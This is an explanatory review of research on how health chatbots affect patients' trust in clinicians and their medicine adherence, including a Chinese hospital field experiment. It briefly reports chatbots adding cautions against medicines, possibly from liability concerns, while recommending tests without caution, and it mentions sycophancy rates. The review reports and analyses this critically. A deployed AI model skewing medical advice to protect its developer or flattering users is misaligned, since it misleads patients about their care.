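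In the more recent Saudi survey, 22 per cent of the 403 users had postponed a visit to a physician because the AI's advice reassured them, and 25 per cent had sought care because the AI recommended it. These effects nearly cancel out in a count of visits, but they could still matter a great deal to patients if people who needed care stayed at home. Alateeq and colleagues did not assess whether the decisions were appropriate.

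The same users gave AI only 2.7 out of 5 for accuracy, and mostly agreed that they trusted physicians more. Raynes and Maese found that a third of recent American users trusted AI health information, a third distrusted it and the rest did neither. KFF, however, reports that 69 per cent of those who had asked about physical health trusted AI at least a fair amount. Different answer options probably explain much of the gap between the two findings. A patient with a low opinion of chatbots in general may still act on a particular answer about her tablets.

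### Patients who felt dismissed

Some people turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy with their clinicians. In the Gallup survey, 21 per cent of recent users said one reason was that they had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. If a future survey finds that chatbot users trust their doctors less than other people do, part of the explanation could be that some were unhappy before they used a chatbot, just as dissatisfaction led some patients to search online.

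There is little sign yet that chatbot users trust their clinicians more or less than other people do. Yun and Bickmore measured trust in the health care team with a 29-item scale and found almost no correlation with chatbot use (−0.06). Given their sample size, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.05, which rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. A correlation near zero could also occur if two groups of users offset each other. Patients who felt dismissed may have low trust and use chatbots to check their doctors, while keen and well-informed patients may have high trust and use them to prepare.

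Patients who felt dismissed may well have good reason to second-guess their clinicians. The rare-disease respondents had seen an average of seven health professionals before getting a correct diagnosis, and 37 per cent had waited three years or more. One parent, whose son was diagnosed before chatbots were available, told Blease and colleagues that AI would have helped them "push harder against the doctors who were dismissing his symptoms". A parent who pushes harder might score lower on a trust scale but still get the child the right treatment sooner.

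Others use a chatbot because they cannot see a clinician. Among recent users with household incomes under $24,000, 32 per cent said they had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 per cent of those earning $180,000 or more. Some of them may have no current treatment plan to follow. Others may be trying to manage an old prescription with no one to ask, so a chatbot's advice to "talk to your doctor" is of little use to them. A survey that groups these people with patients who consult a chatbot after every appointment will average very different effects on adherence.

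## Laboratory and scenario experiments on conflicting and persuasive advice

Randomly assigning which advice people see lets researchers separate the effect of a chatbot from people's reasons for using one, which surveys of chatbot users cannot do. In these experiments, people trusted a doctor less when an AI disagreed, and laypeople found both correct and incorrect AI explanations persuasive. But people rated advice lower when they knew it came from an AI. Almost all participants judged invented cases, so the results are better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in real treatment.

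### When an AI disagrees with the doctor

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Disagrees*, gave 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr Alex", who discussed their worries and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Dr Alex then offered to ask an AI called CareBot for a second opinion, and CareBot either agreed or disagreed.

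When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants thought the medical advice was more uncertain, and those who saw more uncertainty trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor was lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, links perceived laziness to disagreement, but the article's abstract and an earlier conference abstract, *Does Consulting AI for a Second Opinion Undermine Patients' Trust in Their Doctors?* (2025), both link it to agreement.

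The experiment differed in important ways from consulting a chatbot at home. Dr Alex was itself a chatbot playing a human doctor, and according to Penn State, the effects appeared only among participants who found it human-like. The doctor also requested the second opinion, which may be why some participants thought Dr Alex lazy. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults trusted an imaginary doctor less if the doctor used AI, even just for administration. A patient who consults a chatbot herself does not have that reason to think less of her doctor, but she may find a contradiction more worrying if her doctor is not there to discuss it.

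The sample of 135 people was also small. Even with only two equal groups, a study of this size would be likely to detect an effect only if it was about half a standard deviation or larger. The researchers randomly assigned whether CareBot disagreed, but the link between uncertainty and trust is a correlation.

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which some participants saw both opinions. It asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some read only a radiologist's report, which put the risk of cancer at 1 to 2 per cent and recommended another scan in six months. Others also read an AI's assessment, which either agreed or put the risk at 5 to 15 per cent and recommended more tests immediately. In a fourth group, the AI recommended waiting and the radiologist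 recommended immediate tests.

When the radiologist alone recommended waiting, 63 per cent of participants chose to wait. The figure was the same when the AI agreed, but fell to 48 per cent when the AI recommended immediate tests. Participants' rating of the radiologist also fell when the AI disagreed, from 7.45 to 6.82 out of 10. Agreement raised the rating by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. This is some evidence against Ding and Wang's view that a matching assessment from a chatbot strengthens trust in the physician, although a match may raise trust more among patients who are unsure of their doctor than among people reading an invented report.

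The experiment doesn't show that patients ignore an AI that recommends less care than their radiologist. When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI, 65 per cent of participants followed the radiologist's advice, but there was no comparison group in which a radiologist alone recommended immediate tests. If, for example, 80 per cent would have followed that recommendation, the AI's reassurance would have had as large an effect as its warning.

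Other evidence suggests that warnings influence people more than reassurance does. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarises five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation when it told them they did not need care. If this also applies to medicines, chatbots may be more likely to raise patients' doubts about a tablet than to settle them.

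Participants could reasonably prefer the more cautious option. Someone who reads that her risk of cancer might be 15 per cent may want a test now, even if the radiologist is probably right. Madanay and colleagues also found that people who usually want everything possible done in their medical care disagreed more strongly than others with the radiologist who recommended waiting when the AI advised otherwise.

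None of these experiments tested whether a doctor can repair the damage by explaining why the AI disagreed. One researcher from the Dr Alex experiment suggests that a doctor could say a tool has highlighted some points to explore, without mentioning a disagreement. That is unlikely to work with a patient who has already read the chatbot's answer.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

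A chatbot would probably give the woman with the aching thighs reasons as well as a verdict on her statin, and she may not be able to tell whether the reasons are good. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much such reasons affect people's judgement in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In one experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. Each participant judged every photograph once with an AI's answer and once without it. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: a heat map of the image, similar photographs, or a few sentences written by a language model, GPT-4V.

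Overall, the AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer with heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer with similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
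| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong. They still raised average accuracy because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12 = 7.7. With the same gains and losses per photograph, they would lower average accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 61 per cent of the time.

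However, average accuracy counts missing a melanoma, which may be fatal, the same as mistaking a harmless mole for one, which may lead to an unnecessary appointment. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles.

Written explanations may be more persuasive than heat maps because they are easier to follow. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, so a layperson who looked at the photograph again would see apparent support for the wrong answer. Participants' confidence was also a poorer guide to their accuracy when a wrong answer came with a written explanation.

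The design may exaggerate how persuasive chatbots are. A separate image model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V had to explain that diagnosis even when it was wrong. A chatbot that makes its own diagnosis might express doubt. Xu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound more confident. But participants could not ask questions, and a longer conversation might have persuaded them more.

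The researchers also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs, which was a harder task. Wrong AI answers had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which fits the finding that medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did in the same task. But without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

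If physicians are better at spotting an AI's mistakes, a chatbot's error could cause a disagreement that the patient would struggle to judge. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the likely result, in which the doctor has to work out what is wrong and also persuade the patient to give up an answer she already believes.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

In half the conditions of the skin experiment, participants decided before they saw the AI's answer. In the other half, they saw the AI's answer first, then made a final decision with it hidden. The concern is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer seen.

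Xu, Hu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they were right only on photographs that the AI got right, and wrong on both that it got wrong. The share of laypeople who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Final accuracy was almost the same in either order. Among physicians who read written explanations, the increase in deference was larger, at 19 points. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people became more deferential when they saw the AI's explanation first, though the evidence for laypeople is weaker than this suggests.

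The measure of deference is also crude because it depends on two photographs. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed would get both wrong a quarter of the time.

The order in which patients receive advice could still matter, because they may judge the second explanation against the first. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot about her ache before an appointment may judge her doctor's explanation against the chatbot's. Testing this would require an experiment that gives participants advice from both a chatbot and a doctor, in random order.

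### Why hidden and disclosed sources give different results

Experiments seem to disagree about whether people trust AI advice too much or too little. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reported what they call overtrust in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them, and had an older language model, GPT-3, write alternative answers. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI's answers. In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, participants did no better than guessing when they tried to tell the AI's answers from the doctors'.

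In the second experiment, participants who did not know the source rated accurate AI answers 4.26 out of 5 for trustworthiness and doctors' answers 3.85. Less accurate AI answers scored 4.06, which was not significantly different from the doctors' score. Ratings of willingness to follow the advice were in the same order (4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for less accurate ones and 3.68 for doctors), but these differences were not statistically significant.

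The word "overtrust" is too strong for some of these results. An answer counted as less accurate if, for example, one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe", so a participant who trusted it was not necessarily making a mistake. The doctors' answers were also short website replies, and some were hard to follow. One began, "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways." A patient's own doctor would probably explain things better in person.

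Other researchers kept the text the same and changed only the stated source. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants answers to questions about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, and said the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with AI. In two studies, of 1,050 and 1,230 people, participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI had been involved. In the second study, they were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

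That research dates from the early years of chatbots, but a more recent experiment found a similar penalty for AI advice. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) describes a July 2025 experiment in which 1,502 American adults saw advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. They rated how much they agreed that the patient in the story should take the advice, on a scale from 1 to 4. Agreement averaged 3.36 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT.

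The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Shekar and colleagues mainly compared different texts with the source hidden, which shows how much people liked the writing, whereas the label experiments used identical texts, which shows how people felt about the source. Someone who uses a chatbot knows it is a chatbot and also reads its fluent answer, so both effects apply. Participants rated accurate AI answers about 0.4 standard deviations more trustworthy than the doctors' website replies. In Reis, Reis and Kunde's first study, the AI label lowered reliability ratings by about 0.3 standard deviations. If these figures are comparable, the two effects would nearly cancel out.

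The label penalty is probably smaller among people who choose to use chatbots. More than half of Landrum and colleagues' participants had never used generative AI or had tried it only once or twice, and people with more experience rated all the sources more favourably. Landrum and colleagues, like Reis, Reis and Kunde in their second study, excluded people who could not identify the source they had been shown, so both sets of results apply to people who noticed the label.

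The content of the advice affected participants' agreement with it at least as much as its source did. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest pain, and gave others accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Agreement that the patient should take the advice averaged 3.40 for the expected advice and 3.12 for the surprising advice. This difference was nearly twice the one between the human nurse and the AI sources, and it was larger for chest pain than for a question about diet.

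This may be a problem for preventive medicines. The 70-year-old man on ramipril felt well before he started it and dizzy afterwards. "Stop the tablets" may sound more sensible to him than "carry on and get up slowly", whether the advice comes from a chatbot or a doctor. Landrum and colleagues did not test that case or clearly wrong advice.

The study also examined medical scepticism, which combines doubts about medical care with confidence in managing one's own health. More sceptical people thought the AI nurse was more competent, but the correlation was small (0.18), and there was no correlation for ChatGPT. These results give little support to the claim that sceptics will transfer their trust from clinicians to the general-purpose chatbots that people mostly use.

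### Why people with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone

Patients can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten invented cases each and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some used one of three now-old models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

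When given the full case directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time and chose the right action 56 per cent of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 45 per cent of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do and were worse at identifying conditions.

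Some of the loss happened because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users' choices were not much more accurate.

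Newer models may ask better questions but still give poor advice if the man on ramipril does not mention his diarrhoea. Researchers also need to test them with people, because when Bean et al. replaced their participants with simulated patients, the models did better and the results only weakly matched those from real users. The sycophancy rates that Ping et al. and Manoranjan et al. found with simulated patients may therefore poorly predict the rates in real conversations.

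### What stated intentions can predict about treatment

Scenario experiments are useful for comparing ways of giving advice because testing every version on patients would be slow, and giving them potentially harmful advice would be unethical. But willingness to follow advice in an invented case is an even weaker measure of adherence than intended compliance, because the participant has no treatment to follow.

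A change in trust may not lead to an equal change in behaviour. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 Germans to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when an AI only highlighted features of the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the advice fell by about half as much, from 5.62 to 5.42, and that difference could be due to chance. This fits the weak association between trust and adherence found in earlier research.

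People's choices can also differ from their stated willingness to follow advice. Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Although participants said they were less willing to follow the AI's advice, 18.5 per cent saved the link to the AI service, compared with 19.3 per cent for the human doctor's. Saving a link may only show curiosity, but it was the only behaviour these label experiments measured.

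The size of an effect is even harder to apply to real treatment. In the lung scan experiment, the AI's disagreement reduced the share of people who followed the radiologist by 15 percentage points, far more than the 2 to 4 points in most of the studies of prescription records. But everyone in that group read that the AI disagreed with the radiologist. If a chatbot contradicted the clinician for only one patient in ten, and those patients reacted as strongly, the share of all patients who followed their clinician would fall by 1.5 points.

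Real patients might react more or less strongly than that. Many know their doctor, whereas Schaffernak and colleagues set their cases in unfamiliar clinics so that participants' feelings about their own doctors would not affect the results. A trusted doctor might settle a disagreement with one phone call. Patients are also ill or worried. Chen and colleagues did study real patients in their hospital experiment, but they measured intended compliance, and people can change their minds after they go home. The woman on the statin might sincerely say that she will keep taking it, then reconsider when her thighs hurt.

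## A hospital field experiment that gave patients a chatbot before their visit

In the summer of 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors at a Chinese hospital (*Directional AI Advice*). The patients offered the chatbot received fewer prescriptions and had more tests than the others. Fewer of them said they would follow their doctor's advice fully, but hospital records show no clear change in whether they bought their medicines or completed their tests. The experiment is strong evidence that offering patients a chatbot can change what doctors prescribe, but weaker evidence about why. It does not show whether patients took the medicines they bought.

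### Two layers of randomisation

The experiment took place at a large public hospital in Sichuan province, where most patients come from rural areas. Patients book specialists directly, without a family doctor to advise them, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes.

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 179 physicians to two groups. Whenever an adult booked online with one of the 117 physicians in the first group, the hospital sent the patient a link to the chatbot with 50% probability. None of the patients of the 62 physicians in the second group received the chatbot. The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025.

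| Physicians | Patients received a link | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | Yes | 5,828 |
| The same 117 | No | 5,838 |
| The other 62 | No | 6,010 |

Comparing patients with and without a link who saw the same 117 physicians gives the effect of being offered the chatbot. The other 62 physicians were included to detect spillover. If physicians had changed how they treated everyone after seeing chatbot users, outcomes for patients without a link would have differed between the two groups of physicians. The physicians did not know about the experiment.

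A start-up built the chatbot by adapting a general-purpose language model. Patients received the link when they booked, on average a day before the visit, and a separate message encouraged them to use it. They could describe symptoms or ask about medicines, and an on-screen message reminded them to follow their physician's recommendations. The link expired after the visit, so patients could not use this chatbot to second-guess what the doctor had told them. Their situation therefore differed from that of the woman with the aching thighs, who consults a chatbot two weeks after agreeing to take a statin.

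Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1 per cent. Younger people, men, people in formal employment and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

The researchers preregistered the experiment in *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025) and named prescriptions and tests among the main outcomes, so they are unlikely to have picked those outcomes because the results were striking. However, they had planned to run the experiment for two weeks, and they did not report any effect on the length of visits, which they had also listed as a main outcome.

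### What the chatbot told patients

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 patient messages from 956 visits, along with the chatbot's replies. Most conversations (81.5 per cent) consisted of one message and one reply. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong, while 12 per cent asked about treatment. The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up medicines and tests. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11 per cent of messages and tests in 9 per cent, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60 per cent of its replies.

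The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o, to check whether each reply recommended the treatment or test and whether it included a caution, such as a side effect or a warning against use. The table gives the results as shares of the replies that mentioned each topic.

| Topic | Replies that mentioned it | Recommended without caution | Included a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 58% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
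| Ordinary medicines | 59% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 18% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

Chen and colleagues call advice like this directional, meaning that it leans systematically one way. The chatbot was wary of ordinary medicines but still recommended one in 63 per cent of the replies that mentioned them, usually with a caution. It was much more negative about antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine.

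The scoring rules probably widened the gap a little. A reply that listed tests and their purposes counted as recommending them, while a reply that told the patient to ask a doctor whether to take a medicine did not count as recommending it. But the difference in cautions is far too large for the rules to explain.

Other chatbots showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six recommended tests without caution in at least 92 per cent of mentions. They recommended ordinary medicines without caution in 10 to 56 per cent of mentions, depending on the model, so a patient's wariness may depend on which chatbot she asks.

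### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

Without a link, 88.8 per cent of visits to the 117 physicians ended with a prescription. With a link, the share was about four and a half percentage points lower. The estimates in the table are adjusted for patients' characteristics and differences between physicians. The average rates cover both groups, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

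| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of being offered the chatbot, in points | Estimated effect on users, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −27 (−34 to −19) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) | −13 (−21 to −5) |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | −9 (−16 to −2) |
| Any test | 23% | +2.7 (+1.1 to +4.3) | +16 (+7 to +25) |
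| Another visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to +0.2) | −7 (−15 to +1) |

The results for prescriptions overall and for tests are the most reliable. They hold when the analysis includes only each patient's first visit during the month, whereas the fall in antibiotics is then small enough that it could be due to chance. Spending per visit fell by about 7 yuan (roughly one US dollar) on medicines and rose by about 6 yuan on tests, so total spending hardly changed, but the estimate for test spending is very uncertain.

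The small fall in return visits might mean that patients got better care the first time, or that they felt less need to come back. Chen and colleagues do not treat the fall as evidence of better health.

### From the effect of being offered the chatbot to the effect on users

Most patients who received the link ignored it, so the average for the whole group understates what happened to those who used it. Comparing users directly with everyone else would be misleading, because users were younger and more often on a first visit, and might have received fewer prescriptions anyway. The researchers instead divided the effect of being offered the chatbot by the share who used it:

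effect on users = effect of being offered the chatbot ÷ share who used it = −4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ −27 points

An example with 1,000 visits in each group shows why this works. Patients who received the link have 46 fewer visits that end with a prescription than patients who did not, and they used the chatbot before 171 of their visits. If the link made no difference to the other 829, the whole reduction of 46 came from those 171 visits, which is 27 per cent of them (46 ÷ 171).

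The calculation assumes that patients were randomly assigned and that nobody in the comparison group used this chatbot, and both conditions seem to hold. It also assumes that the offer had no effect on people who did not use the chatbot, which is more doubtful. Chen's registration describes a plan to prompt patients to learn about their conditions and prepare for the visit. Some might have done this by searching online or asking a different chatbot. If this lowered prescribing by one percentage point among the 829 who did not use the chatbot, they would account for about 8 of the 46 missing prescriptions, and the effect on users would be 22 points instead of 27.

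The estimates for users may be too high. The chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in about 131 replies, so at most 14 per cent of users read anything about it, yet the estimated fall in those prescriptions among users is 13 percentage points. If warnings about traditional medicine caused that fall, nearly everyone who read one would otherwise have received such a prescription, although fewer than one visit in five normally ends with one. Even a fall of 5 points, the smallest in the interval, would require about a third of those readers to have avoided a prescription.

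General warnings about medicines may have made users reluctant to accept any remedy, including traditional ones the chatbot never mentioned. If not, the offer may have affected non-users, or the estimate may be too high by chance. The effect of being offered the chatbot is the safer figure because estimating it does not require assuming that the offer had no effect on non-users.

The experiment also had no group that used a neutral chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effect of using a chatbot at all. The changes in treatment matched the advice, which makes it plausible that the advice caused them. But patients who had organised their thoughts beforehand may also have described their symptoms more clearly, and a doctor who hears a clearer account might order a test before prescribing anything. Comparing two chatbots that differed only in their cautions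 would show how much the direction of the advice matters.

### Intended compliance and what patients then did

Patients could complete a short survey on the day of the visit or the day after, and were paid 2 to 10 yuan for doing so. Only 13 per cent of visits led to a response: 640 from patients who received the link, 789 from other patients of the same physicians and 818 from patients of the other 62 physicians. The comparisons below use 1,418 responses from patients of the 117 physicians.

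| Response | Average rate | Effect of being offered the chatbot, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very satisfied with the visit | 86% | −3.2 (−7.1 to +0.7) |
| Communication was very smooth | 85% | −3.5 (−7.2 to +0.2) |
| Will fully comply with the doctor's advice | 87% | −4.1 (−7.8 to −0.4) |

Only the fall in intended compliance is statistically significant by the usual standard, and only narrowly. Before adjustment, 84.5 per cent of respondents who received the link intended to comply fully, compared with 90 per cent of those who did not receive it. After adjustment, the fall was 4.1 percentage points. This is close to the gap that Finkelstein and colleagues found between Swedes with and without a doctor in the family, although that study used prescription records rather than intentions.

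Uneven response rates could explain part of the fall. Patients who received the link were less likely to answer than those who didn't (11.0 against 13.5 per cent). If the offer discouraged about 150 people from answering, and all of them would have promised to comply fully, the unadjusted gap would shrink from 5.5 points to 2.6. Selection could therefore account for about half of the gap, but probably not all.

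Physicians whose patients might have had the chatbot also reported lower compliance. In a survey that 171 of the 179 physicians completed after the experiment, the share who called their patients "very compliant" was 5.7 percentage points lower in this group. But these physicians were more likely to say that patients described their symptoms very clearly (24.8 against 19.4 per cent) and that communication was very smooth (36.7 against 30.6 per cent). Doctors seemed to find the conversations easier, although patients found them slightly harder. Perhaps patients arrived with more questions than a nine-minute consultation could answer.

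The physicians' answers only weakly support the patient survey. Each physician gave a general opinion of a month's patients, without rating chatbot users separately. Only about one in twelve of the online bookings in this group involved someone who had used the chatbot, and a difference of 5.7 points is about six physicians. Chen and colleagues also tested whether physicians' answers varied with the share of their patients who used the chatbot, but the result for compliance could have been due to chance.

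In the records, patients who received the chatbot link were about as likely as others to attend their appointment, buy the medicines the doctor prescribed and complete the tests. If chatbots compete with doctors as a source of authority, adherence should fall when a clinic offers one. The survey responses fit that prediction, but the records of medicine purchases do not.

One explanation is that some patients who did not want an antibiotic may have said so during the consultation, and the doctor may not have prescribed one. If they discussed the options, that would be shared decision-making rather than non-adherence. The patients who did receive prescriptions would then be more willing, on average, to fill them, which could hide a fall in purchases that would otherwise have appeared.

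Buying a medicine is also an early step in treatment, and an easy one in China, where hospitals dispense most medicines themselves and patients can collect them before going home. The records do not show whether patients took the first tablet, skipped doses or stopped after a week. The experiment therefore provides reasonable evidence that the chatbot did not cause many patients to abandon treatment on the day of the visit, but no evidence on whether they took their medicines as prescribed and kept taking them, which matters for long-term medicines.

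### Which physicians changed their decisions

The effects were much larger among physicians who said that knowledge patients had gained elsewhere was "very helpful". Their patients were 10.4 percentage points less likely to get a prescription if they received the link, and 9.4 points more likely to have a test. Among other physicians' patients, the likelihood of a prescription fell by 3.5 points and that of a test rose by 0.7. Prescribing fell by 3.2 points among physicians who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations, compared with 6.8 points among the rest.

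This fits the idea that patients raised what they had read and receptive doctors acted on it. Among survey respondents who had used the chatbot, 80.6 per cent said they had told their physician. However, the researchers asked physicians for their opinions after the experiment, and meeting several well-prepared patients might have made a doctor more positive about patients' own research.

The figure for receptive physicians is another reason to doubt the estimates for users. If 17.1 per cent of their patients used the chatbot, a fall of 10.4 points would mean that prescribing fell by 61 points among users. It is hard to believe that the chatbot had so large an effect when it usually gave users only one reply.

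Chen and colleagues also compared physicians by how much they had prescribed between January and May, before the experiment began. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among physicians who had prescribed more of it than was typical in their department, and by 0.5 points among the rest. Antibiotic prescriptions fell by 2.2 and 0.3 points, respectively. The chatbot may therefore have restrained some overprescribing. But physicians who prescribe a drug more often can also cut back more, and the researchers did not assess whether the prescriptions no longer written would have been appropriate.

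Doctors may also have ordered the extra tests to protect themselves against later complaints from well-informed patients. Chen and colleagues think this is less likely, because most of the increase came from receptive doctors, but they could not observe the consultations. Miao and Wang (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Professional Decision-Making*, registered an experiment for 2026 that could help to settle this. Actors playing patients present doctors with diagnostic suggestions from an AI, so the researchers know what each doctor heard.

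### Spillover and what persisted

Patients without a link received similar treatment whichever group their physician belonged to, so physicians do not seem to have changed their general habits after seeing chatbot users. The differences between the two groups of physicians disappeared once the experiment ended.

So few of the physicians' patients used the chatbot that the physicians had little to learn from in a month. If half of a doctor's patients arrived with advice against antibiotics, the doctor might prescribe fewer to everyone or get better at explaining why an antibiotic was necessary, and the experiment cannot rule out either effect.

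From October to December 2025, Chen and colleagues followed up the patients of the 117 physicians. Just under half had come back for at least one visit, with no clear difference between patients who had received the link and those who had not. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared (−0.3 points, interval −1.9 to 1.3). Tests were still 1.6 points more common among patients who had received the link, but this could be chance (interval about −0.2 to 3.4).

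If the effect on tests is real, patients may have kept asking for tests because of one conversation months earlier, or because they went on to use other chatbots. The effect on prescriptions disappeared, which suggests that using a chatbot once does not put people off medicines for long. This finding cannot be extended to patients who consult a chatbot every week.

### Liability or sound medicine

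Chen and colleagues attribute the direction of the advice to developers' fear of being sued. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives this some support, because its October 2025 update kept the goal of protecting the company from legal harm. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interprets changes to the company's usage policies in a similar way. But the Model Spec's rule on medical advice discourages definitive professional advice in general, which could include telling someone to have a scan, and does not favour tests over medicines. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also override the rule. OpenAI's rules may not have applied to the hospital's chatbot at all, because Chen and colleagues do not identify the model it used.

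They also point to the variation between models, arguing that models from different developers would not differ so much if the cautions simply reflected medical evidence. This is a good reason to think that design choices matter, but it does not show that liability drove those choices. Models from the same developer also differed, although one company faces much the same legal risk for each. Some of the variation also came from the scoring. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and the researchers counted this as a recommendation without caution.

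Many of the cautions could simply be good advice. The patients had not yet seen a doctor, and some of the warnings were about self-treatment. The chatbot advised one patient against taking antibiotics without a prescription for tooth pain caused by grinding, because antibiotics would not relieve it, and in another reply it recommended a blood count if a fever lasted beyond the third day. Most doctors would probably agree with both recommendations.

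Antibiotics are also widely overused in China. *Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescriptions in Chinese Primary Health Care* classed 50.7 per cent of 1.3 million antibiotic prescriptions in the city of Yinchuan as inappropriate, 36.0 per cent as potentially appropriate and 13.3 per cent as appropriate. If a chatbot discouraged antibiotic use indiscriminately in a place like that, about half of the prescriptions patients avoided would be inappropriate and about one in eight would be appropriate.

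The chatbot's tendency to recommend tests is harder to defend. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on clinical cases and found that most models recommended unnecessary visits, tests or referrals more often than the physicians did. A test can also harm a patient if a false alarm leads to a biopsy or months of worry, yet the chatbot's replies almost never included a caution about testing.

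The warnings about antibiotics therefore look mostly sound, while the support for tests looks excessive. Concern about liability may have contributed to both. Another possible cause is that models learn from medical texts that describe drug side effects at length but rarely discuss the drawbacks of a blood test. Doctors could separate good advice from bias by judging each caution and recommendation in the logs without knowing its source.

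Patients can also misapply correct advice. For example, a patient who learns not to take leftover antibiotics may conclude that antibiotics are bad for her and refuse the ones her doctor prescribes for pneumonia.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

Few health systems prescribe as freely as this hospital, where 87 per cent of visits ended with a prescription and 18 per cent with traditional Chinese medicine. Where doctors prescribe less, a chatbot has fewer prescriptions to prevent, and a larger share of those it prevents may be necessary. *Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* reports that 14.5 per cent of antibiotic prescriptions in a Dutch study were inappropriate. If a chatbot reduced prescriptions indiscriminately there, most of those it prevented would be ones that patients needed. The comparison is rough because studies define "inappropriate" differently, and two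 studies in the same review found rates of 10.9 and 80.5 per cent within China.

Patients at the hospital also rarely see the same specialist twice. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years might give less weight to a chatbot's warning, or might find the warning easier to discuss. Most users asked about symptoms rather than existing treatment, so the results are more relevant to whether a doctor prescribes a new medicine than to whether the 70-year-old man keeps taking his ramipril. Chatbots with a different purpose, such as the one in the PreA trial, may have different effects.

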